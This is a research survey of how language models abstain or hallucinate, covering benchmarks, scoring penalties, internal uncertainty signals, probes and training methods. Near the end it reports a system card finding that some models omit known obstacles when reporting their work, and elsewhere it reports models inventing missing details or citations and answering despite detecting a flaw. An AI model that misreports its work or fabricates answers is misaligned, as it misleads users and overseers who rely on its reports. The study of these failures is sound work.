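A developer who added the safeguard would lower every model's score under ordinary grading but raise it under grading with the penalty. Every score also rose when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models, so the gain depends more on the penalty itself than on stating it.

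Stating the rule had some effect. Without the safeguard, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty of 1 was unstated and 0.18 when it was stated, and the other three models improved too. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they all scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

The instructions in such a test mention both abstaining and the threshold, and either could change a model's behaviour. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated their effects using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase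 lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make models abstain more.

Some of the decisions were also inconsistent. A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at a low threshold but answer it at a higher one. In one of the 12 versions, the decisions on up to 40% of questions could not have come from a model that followed the rule and had fixed beliefs.

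Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be correct, in case they had not known. For example, the prompt might state that a candidate answer had an 80% chance of being correct. The model should then give that answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. The average response was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Poor self-knowledge therefore cannot fully explain the behavior of these models.

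A developer can apply the threshold outside the model by comparing it with an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Moon obtained these estimates by asking each model whether its own answer was right, then recalibrating them on labelled questions. Applying the threshold this way guarantees that raising it never increases the number of questions the model answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the method beat the "I abstain" line when the calibration and test questions came from the same datasets. When it was calibrated on one collection of trivia questions and tested on another, it did worse than that line at a threshold of 0.75. The external threshold has the same weakness under distribution shift as the calibration methods described earlier.

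Moon worked alone and tested mostly small models, which seem to respond to thresholds less than frontier models do. Still, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. As the stated penalty rose, the models kept answering and their average scores became negative, especially on harder benchmarks. Telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty had almost no effect.

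*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 frontier models an explicit "I don't know" option and stated penalties for errors. One penalty was 100 points per error, which makes answering worthwhile only above about 99% confidence. According to Moon, stating the penalties only partly changed how often models abstained in this study and another.

None of these prompting experiments directly tests Kalai and colleagues' main proposal, which is to change the scores that developers use while building models. The experiments change only the instructions given to finished models. A model that ignores a penalty in a prompt might still have learned to guess less if its developer had selected for that throughout training.

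### Lack of knowledge or a bad incentive?

Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. He tried to separate them with 900 questions that asked for sources in law, science and medicine. Some had well-known sources, some had real but obscure ones, and some had none. A model is unlikely to know a source in either of the last two cases, but the honest answers to them would differ.

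Across 12 versions of open models, the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. The low rate for base models is consistent with the theorem, which covers errors of every kind and does not require a base model to cite anything. Explicitly asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models but not in the base models. A prompt that only asked for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

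These results fit the incentive argument, since a grader that counts citations without checking them would favour the further-trained models. But Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to provide sources they do not have. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and notes that a proper test would have to change the reward during training.

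The proposed scoring also faces practical objections. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could do well on tests that specify one and still guess in ordinary conversation. The rule also sorts every reply into correct, wrong or abstaining, with no category for a partly correct biography or a useful hedge such as "probably in the autumn".

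## How often do current language models abstain when they should?

Models differ widely in how often they abstain when they should. On difficult factual questions, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, while two OpenAI models released in November 2026 gave wrong answers to more than half of theirs. There is less evidence about how current models handle questions that have no answer. One broad test of such questions covers models from 2024 and early 2025, which often answered anyway.

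### Three reasons to abstain

A question may have an answer that the model doesn't know, such as Colin Merivale's birthday in the previous section. This is absent knowledge, which more training data could supply.

Other questions cannot be answered as written. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give when the vet has prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out. More training data would not supply the weight, so the model has to notice that it is missing.

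A model may also face an unfamiliar kind of task, such as planning repairs to a machine with an unusual design. It could know every relevant fact and still combine them badly.

AbstentionBench mainly tests whether models abstain on unanswerable questions, while AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests whether they abstain when they lack the knowledge to answer. Neither was designed to test abstention on unfamiliar kinds of task, and a good score on one is weak evidence that a model would score well on the other.

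### Questions without an answer

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It also includes answerable ones, to catch models that abstain too readily. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish six kinds of unanswerable question. The examples in the table are made up, except for the one about the dog.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | What did Cleopatra eat on her tenth birthday? |
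| False premise | Why do penguins live at the North Pole? |
| Stale (the answer may have changed since training) | Who won last night's match? |
| Subjective | Is jazz better than opera? |
| Underspecified context | How much of the drug should the dog get? |
| Underspecified intent | What is the capital of Georgia? (The country or the US state?) |

The researchers created unanswerable questions from three of the maths and science datasets by deleting everything before the final question. For example, "Ana has 3 boxes of 12 pencils. How many pencils does she have?" would become "How many pencils does she have?"

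A reply counts as abstention if the model says it doesn't know, expresses uncertainty, points out what is wrong with the question, or answers only part of it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, classifies each reply. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Models seldom abstained on answerable questions, so they differ most in recall.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample of replies. If it mistakes abstentions for answers at the same rate as it mistakes answers for abstentions, its errors make models look more alike than they are. A model that abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions will appear to abstain on about 80%, and one that abstains on 10% will appear to abstain on about 20%.

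The 20 models include OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Some are the same model at different stages of training, and all are now several generations old.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model was consistently ahead. For example, o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises but not overall.

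Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average recall. The judge's mistakes could hide a small improvement with size, but probably not a large one.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. More accurate models tended to abstain more often on maths problems with missing details, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training. This may be because a model that has learned more facts also has more outdated ones to answer with.

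### Reasoning training made abstention worse

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from: a version of DeepSeek R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, abstention was 24% lower in the reasoning models. They also abstained less on maths and science questions, which reasoning training concentrates on, even though s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen on the answerable ones.

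The reasoning models often invented the missing information. For example, if a question asked how many pencils Ana has but didn't give the number of boxes, a model might assume a number and then calculate correctly from it. The models' intermediate steps expressed doubt more often than ordinary replies did, but their final answers were still definite.

Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same on one maths dataset and got worse on another. Longer reasoning had mixed results for o1.

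Two pairs of models are a small sample, but Tülu 3, an open model family whose developers published each stage of its training, shows the same pattern. The first two stages, which used example replies and human preferences, improved abstention on most kinds of question. Abstention got worse after the last stage, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this kind of reward trains a model to give a definite answer every time, much as ordinary grading does.

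Questions with missing details were an exception, because Tülu's abstention on them dropped sharply in the first stage. The researchers suggest that its training examples contained too few such questions, in which case developers could add more.

A system prompt describing when to abstain also helped both ordinary and reasoning models abstain when they should, without making them abstain much more on answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt improves the models' underlying reasoning about uncertainty. Even if they are right, a developer who only needs fewer made-up answers could still use it.

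### Questions with answers the model may not know

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Every question has a short, definite answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models cannot search the web and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

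A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from textbooks, official documents and similar sources. The researchers tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure the set was difficult enough. The results therefore show how models handle questions at the edge of their knowledge, and the error rates are higher than they would be for everyday facts.

Another language model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about coal coke, the grader marks 24.8 correct, 25 partly correct and 28.0 incorrect. A reply that admits ignorance but mentions two possible answers counts as not attempted, so a model can hedge without losing points.

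If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main measures are

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

In the first results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, published in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest at 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

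Models that got more questions right were not consistently better at abstaining when they didn't know the answer. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were each right on 39% of the questions, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all the questions, for a net score of about −10, while Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% and scored slightly above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, but it was right on only 16% of the questions, so its net score was about −6.

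### Three models on 100 questions

The following made-up results show how the measures can disagree. None of the answers is partly correct.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 68 | 32 | 0 | 100% | 36 | 32% |
| Model B | 68 | 16 | 16 | 50% | 52 | 19% |
| Model C | 10 | 1 | 89 | 1.1% | 9 | 9% |

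Models A and B both answer 68% of the questions correctly, but B abstains on half of the questions that A gets wrong. Accuracy doesn't measure this difference.

Model C has by far the lowest hallucination rate, but it answers only 11 questions. We therefore can't conclude much from a low rate unless we also know how many questions the model gets right.

The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose B learns the answers to the 16 questions on which it abstained. It then gets 84 right and 16 wrong, and its net score rises from 52 to 68. But its hallucination rate doubles to 100%, because it makes the same mistakes and no longer abstains on anything.

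The net score is also limited because one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5 in the scoring rule from the previous section. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, the scores are −28 for A, 20 for B and 7 for C. With a 9-point penalty, only C scores above zero. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might use a smaller penalty of half a point, which would reduce the advantage of abstaining on everything.

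### The standings in November 2026

For the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new set, so results from before and after October 2026 are not directly comparable.

On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The best score a year earlier was 4.8. The new questions are harder for most models, so the difference probably understates the improvement.

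Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Argon's net score ranked third at best, so it cannot have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly. It is much more useful than model C in the example, but it still abstained often to achieve its low hallucination rate.

Carbon had the best balance of right and wrong answers, but Argon better fits the description of least likely to hallucinate, which Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gave to Carbon. Google at first offered Carbon only to selected cybersecurity users, so most people could not use the top-scoring model.

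Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on that date, at 68%. We calculated the missing figures for Fable and Carbon from the published ones and marked them "about" in the table.

| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

Fable answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Fable would score higher under ordinary grading, 68 to 59. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, Carbon would score higher, about 45 to 2. A developer who checks every answer anyway might reasonably prefer Fable, but Carbon is probably the better choice if answers go directly to patients.

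Not all newer models have become more cautious. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but it still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer.

Those rates are nonetheless lower than those of some earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5 had a rate of 81% when the benchmark launched, and *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) reports 86% for GPT-5.5 in June. Both figures come from the old questions, so it is unclear how much of the fall reflects a change in the models' behaviour.

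The same blog post argues that larger models learn to always have an answer. It compares two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and a hallucination rate of 94%, and GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters and a rate of 28%. But comparing a few models from different developers cannot separate the effect of size from that of training. Jackson and colleagues compared more open models and found that larger ones were more accurate but did not have consistently higher or lower hallucination rates.

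The high scores also suggest that reasoning training does not necessarily harm abstention. Artificial Analysis ran both Gemini models at a high effort setting, and they had the two lowest hallucination rates. But the questions in AA-Omniscience cover facts a model may not know, and the prompt encourages abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found the 24% drop on unanswerable questions, without such a prompt. A model could have learned to admit when it doesn't know a fact, such as a court case, and still invent information missing from a question, such as the dog's weight.

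Artificial Analysis now counts abstention in its Intelligence Index, a widely cited overall ranking. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and "non-hallucination" makes up another 5%. If non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that switched from A's behaviour to B's would gain 2.5 points. Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by one point, according to Tom's Hardware. Abstaining can therefore change a model's place in this ranking, unlike in most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked.

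### False premises and unfinished work

Evidence on how newer models handle flawed questions is more anecdotal. One blog post tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on a programming task with contradictory requirements. DeepSeek reasoned for almost four minutes and then wrote code as if the task were possible. GLM took 12 seconds and warned that a literal reading of the request would not work before offering its own version. Because this was a single prompt, it illustrates the difference between the two behaviours but not how often either model shows them.

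Naboulsi's study of made-up citations, described in the previous section, is the closest evidence on how often models abstain when asked about things that don't exist. AA-Omniscience does not test this, because all of its questions have real answers.

When a model carries out a long task, abstaining can mean reporting that it could not finish part of the work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which describes its safety tests, reports that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). For example, a coding model might say that a repair is complete without mentioning that it could not run the tests. This differs from guessing a birthday because the model has already met the obstacle and only needs to mention it.

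Research tasks come closer to testing unfamiliar kinds of work. Anthropic had teams of biologists use Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards. In its system card, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic rates the model as highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The model overestimated how new its ideas were when they were only minor variations on existing work. A benchmark of short factual questions cannot measure this misjudgement, because there is no answer key for a new research plan.

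## Can a language model tell that it does not know?

A language model often contains a usable signal that it lacks an answer, but its output doesn't reliably reflect that signal, and it frequently answers anyway. Other programs can use the signal to decide better than the model whether it should answer, though many of them do worse on questions unlike the ones developers used to build them.

Suppose a user asks a model for Colin Merivale's birthday, which is not in its training data. The model has an internal signal that the answer is missing if its activations differ consistently from those for birthdays it has learned. It reports this signal if it gives a low confidence when asked, and acts on it if it answers "I don't know" instead of inventing a date. Most studies measure only one of these three abilities, and a model that has one may lack the others.

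### Rating its own knowledge

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested two kinds of self-rating on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. These models are many generations old, but later work still builds on the methods.

The first, P(True), rates an answer the model has already written. The researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability usually stayed near 50% whether the answer was right or wrong. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated.

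The second, P(IK), for "I know", estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly before it tries. The researchers asked a model each trivia question 30 times and counted the correct answers. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the fraction of correct answers from the question alone. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was two thirds.

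The table shows how well P(IK) separated the questions the largest model usually answered correctly from the rest. None of the training included the maths word problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
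| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ranking carried over to new tasks to some extent, but the probabilities often did not. On the last-word task, the trivia-trained version gave low probabilities to everything. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. On the maths problems, training on more tasks changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

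P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, responds to the information available. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article in the prompt. But P(IK) may partly measure how hard a question is for any model. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different pretraining data, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's.

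### Stated confidence

Users of commercial models usually cannot see these probabilities, so they have to ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, did this with questions about little-known facts. Under a prompt designed to encourage honest abstention, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 10 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 33 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 45 for Llama 3 8B.

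A model's stated confidence may have little to do with its internal state, since it can learn from human text how confident people usually sound. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal state by inserting the representation of a known concept into the model's activations and asking the model about its state. In some scenarios, the models identified the inserted concept correctly, which suggests that their reports can depend on internal states. But it may be harder for a model to report that it lacks a fact, such as a person's birthday, than to report an inserted concept.

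### Ten answers to one question

Semantic entropy avoids asking the model about its confidence. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask the same question repeatedly and measure how much the meaning of the answers varies:

1. Sample ten answers from the model.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model makes this judgement.
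3. Estimate the probability of each group, and compute the entropy of these probabilities.

In the simplest version, a group's probability is its share of the ten answers. The table shows three made-up cases, including one in which the training data contain the wrong date for Mia Holdner's birthday.

| Question | Ten answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital is Paris" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
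| Merivale's birthday | 3 July (4), 15 June (3), 1 January (2), 9 October (1) | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Holdner's birthday | 8 May (10), which is wrong | 0 | 0 |

The entropy of the wordings is almost as high for Paris as for Merivale's birthday, although the model is not uncertain about the capital. Grouping the answers by meaning removes this misleading sign of uncertainty.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for P(True). The method sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. For example, when some answers gave the exact day a television service launched and others gave only the year, it counted them as different.

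Holdner's birthday is an example of the main kind of error the method misses. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls it a self-consistent error, defined as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same across the model's standard reply and 15 further samples. Drawing a hundred samples would not help, because they would all come from the same model and could repeat its mistake, just as every member of an ensemble may classify a fox as a dog. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from the method's scope, using "confabulation" only for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed.

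### When a name is familiar

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found part of the signal inside the network. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning, and some indicated whether the model recognised an entity, such as an athlete or a film.

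Changing these directions changed whether a chat model refused to answer, so they have a causal effect on refusal. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on the base model, which suggests that the model learned to recognise entities during pretraining and that chat training repurposed this ability. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer.

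In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model declines to answer by default, and recognising a familiar entity suppresses this default. According to the paper, misfires of this mechanism can cause hallucinations.

This mechanism works well for a name that is completely unknown or very well documented. But if Merivale's name is common in the training data but his birthday is missing, the model may suppress its default refusal and guess a date. A question about a moderately well-known person could therefore be more likely to get a made-up answer than one about someone completely unknown.

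### Reasoning models that find the flaw and answer anyway

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied the gap between models' signs that they cannot answer and what they then do. They tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key number. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models did so on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. Otherwise, they invented the missing detail or kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

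The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's hidden states, to distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end. Guessing would be right half the time on an equal mix of the two.

The researchers also interrupted the models and asked for an immediate answer. The models then correctly abstained on more than half of the problems on which they had kept reasoning to the limit. They could also often explain what was wrong with a problem, but that is weaker evidence, because they were asked why the problem was unanswerable, which told them that it was.

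The probes might also be partly detecting traces of editing, since the unsolvable problems were edited versions of ordinary ones. Still, the interruption and probe results together make it likely that these models had detected many of the flaws they did not act on.

Liu and colleagues then used the hidden states to decide when to steer a model towards abstaining. This raised abstention on unsolvable problems from 16.9% to 60.9% for the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% for the strongest. Accuracy on the solvable problems from the same collection never fell by more than 2.5 percentage points.

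### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examine a model's logits just before it writes its first token. They collected tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and subtracted the highest logit among these from the highest logit among all other tokens. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and a negative one that it will abstain. The prediction matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

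The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or needed a document that the researchers had removed. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

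Semantic entropy was barely better than chance on this task, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. A likely reason is that entropy is low both when a model declines the same unanswerable question ten times and when it makes the same false assumption ten times.

Nguyen and colleagues regard the 27% as a failure of control, in which the model has the information but does not use it. The figure alone cannot establish this, because the margin is an imperfect signal and any threshold on it produces some mistakes. The models also wrongly abstained on about 32% of the answerable questions.

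The researchers then looked for the parts of each network that produce the margin. A transformer adds up the outputs of its attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so they could calculate each part's contribution to the margin. They attached an adjustable gate to every part and trained the gates to widen the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, while also pushing all the gates toward open in one run and toward closed in another. The circuit consists of the parts whose gates resisted this pressure, typically about 5% of the network. Parts that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, and parts that promote abstaining in later ones.

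The interventions give a less tidy picture than the circuit's name suggests:

| Intervention | Wrongly answered | Wrongly abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Strengthen the abstaining parts | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Strengthen the answering parts | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Strengthening the abstaining parts prevented about as many wrong answers as it caused wrong abstentions, in percentage terms. A developer could get a similar trade-off by moving the threshold. Removing the answering parts mostly turned abstentions into answers, although it should have made the models more cautious. It also reduced the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing random parts. The answering parts therefore seem to carry much of the information about which questions are answerable, as well as pushing the model to answer.

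The best evidence that models fail to use their own signal comes from a small classifier that takes the circuit's contributions as separate inputs instead of adding them up. It made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and reduced wrong abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Its AUROC was also 8.2 percentage points higher, a gain that can't come from moving the threshold because AUROC doesn't depend on it. A classifier that used an equal number of other parts of the model did no better than the sign of the margin.

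A developer may not need the circuit, though. HaMI, an existing detector that uses the full hidden states, was right on about 79% of the questions. On two question sets the researchers had not used for training, the circuit classifier's advantage over the sign of the margin fell from 12.2 to 6.9 points on average.

The study covers only questions that nobody could answer from the information given. The question about Merivale's birthday has an answer that the model does not know, so the results do not show that the same parts of the model would respond to it.

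### Stating the rewards in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. I-CALM asks the model for its confidence, states the payoff for each outcome, and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4. If a model is right with probability p, answering has an expected payoff of 2p − 1, so it should answer only when p is above 0.7.

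The table compares I-CALM with a plain request for an answer on PopQA, a set of questions, many about obscure facts. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. After each abstention, Zong and colleagues made the model guess to count the correct answers it had withheld.

| Model | Coverage | Wrong among the answers given | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% → 56% | 53.3% → 35.5% | 19% |
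| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% → 71% | 44.4% → 32.2% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% → 45% | 68.3% → 51.5% | 20% |

The models withheld wrong answers much more often than right ones, so they did not simply become more reluctant to answer. But none of them followed the stated rule, under which more than 70% of their answers would have been correct. The published figures imply average payoffs of about 0.34 for GPT-5 mini, 0.37 for Gemini and 0.21 for Llama, all below the 0.40 each model would have received by never answering.

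The points offered for abstaining had much more effect than the penalty for errors. When Zong and colleagues raised the stated penalty from 1 point to 100, at which a model should answer only if it is nearly certain, about 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers were still wrong. The prompt therefore made the models more cautious, but they were not calculating expected scores.

A developer can also ignore the payoffs, collect the stated confidences and reject the answers with the lowest confidence. At the same coverage, this gave fewer wrong answers than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini (32.3%) and more for the other two models.

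I-CALM involves no training, so its generality depends on whether the same prompt works for other questions. Adding both the principles and the reward for abstaining gave the best-targeted abstention in 14 of 15 combinations of models and question sets. The benefit was largest and most consistent on PopQA. On TriviaQA, which has easier questions, it depended more on how much room the model had to improve.

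### Training models to abstain

Reinforcement learning can reward calibrated behaviour directly. In one approach, the model outputs a confidence q and loses (1 − q)² points if its answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The expected loss is lowest when q equals the true probability of being right. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 points on average if it outputs 0.6, and 0.33 if it outputs 0.9. Another approach rewards the decision to answer or abstain. Both rewards apply only to the training questions, so they don't guarantee good calibration elsewhere.

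*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tests the second approach on Qwen3-14B, an open model. The prompt states a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and an abstention earns nothing. This is Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule multiplied by 1 − t.

An earlier phase of the study provides some of the missing evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives, because it changed the reward during training. Three models trained with the error penalty scored higher on both question sets than versions trained with ordinary right-or-wrong grading. For Qwen3-14B, the average score was 0.17 higher on TriviaQA and 0.31 higher on NQ-Open, which consists of real search queries. This supports the claim that ordinary grading encourages guessing, but the test is limited because the researchers scored the models by the same rule that one group had trained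 on, and Qwen3-14B would still have scored slightly higher on NQ-Open by always abstaining.

The main experiment compares reinforcement learning with a separate selector. The selector is a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, trained to predict whether an answer is correct. The system shows the answer if this prediction is above a threshold, and otherwise shows "I don't know". All training and calibration used TriviaQA questions. The table averages coverage over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

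| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA answers wrong | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the stated threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (best-scoring of four versions) | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| The original model's P(True), recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

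Reinforcement learning roughly halved the error rate on TriviaQA but cut coverage by almost two thirds. The selector answered slightly more questions and made fewer errors. Training it took about two hours over three runs, compared with almost 24 hours over 12 runs for reinforcement learning.

On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than always abstaining. At a threshold of 0.65, 84% of the selector's answers were right on TriviaQA, but only 54% were on NQ-Open. The selector still ranked the NQ-Open answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.852 on TriviaQA. As with P(IK), its ranking carried over to NQ-Open much better than its probabilities did.

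Automatic grading overcounts errors because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the listed ones. After a partial human check, the selector's advantage on TriviaQA was almost unchanged, but its NQ-Open score was close to zero, so on NQ-Open it may do about as well as never answering.

The weak reinforcement learning results do not rule out the approach. Each run used only 504 questions, and the differences between versions varied with the random seed. The training method also compares each sampled reply with the average reward of the others in its group, so the threshold affects the comparison only if at least one reply is an abstention. In a group of four answers, two of them right, a right answer gets the same learning signal of 0.67 whether the threshold is 0.6 or 0.9, because the larger penalty at 0.9 lowers all four rewards equally. A model that never abstains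 therefore gets no direct information about how heavily errors are penalized.

### Does the detector of ignorance fail on new questions?

A truth probe looks for a direction in the model's hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements such as "Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, they were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement as truer than nearly every true one. Probes in the middle layers handled both kinds, but a developer who tested only on simple statements could not have known to avoid the early layers.

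*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that probes generally fail on new tasks, and argues that models represent truth along different directions for different tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that this claim is too strong. Probes on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and some transferred well to other kinds. However, a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on several other kinds of true and false statements. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists, but training on one dataset may not find it.

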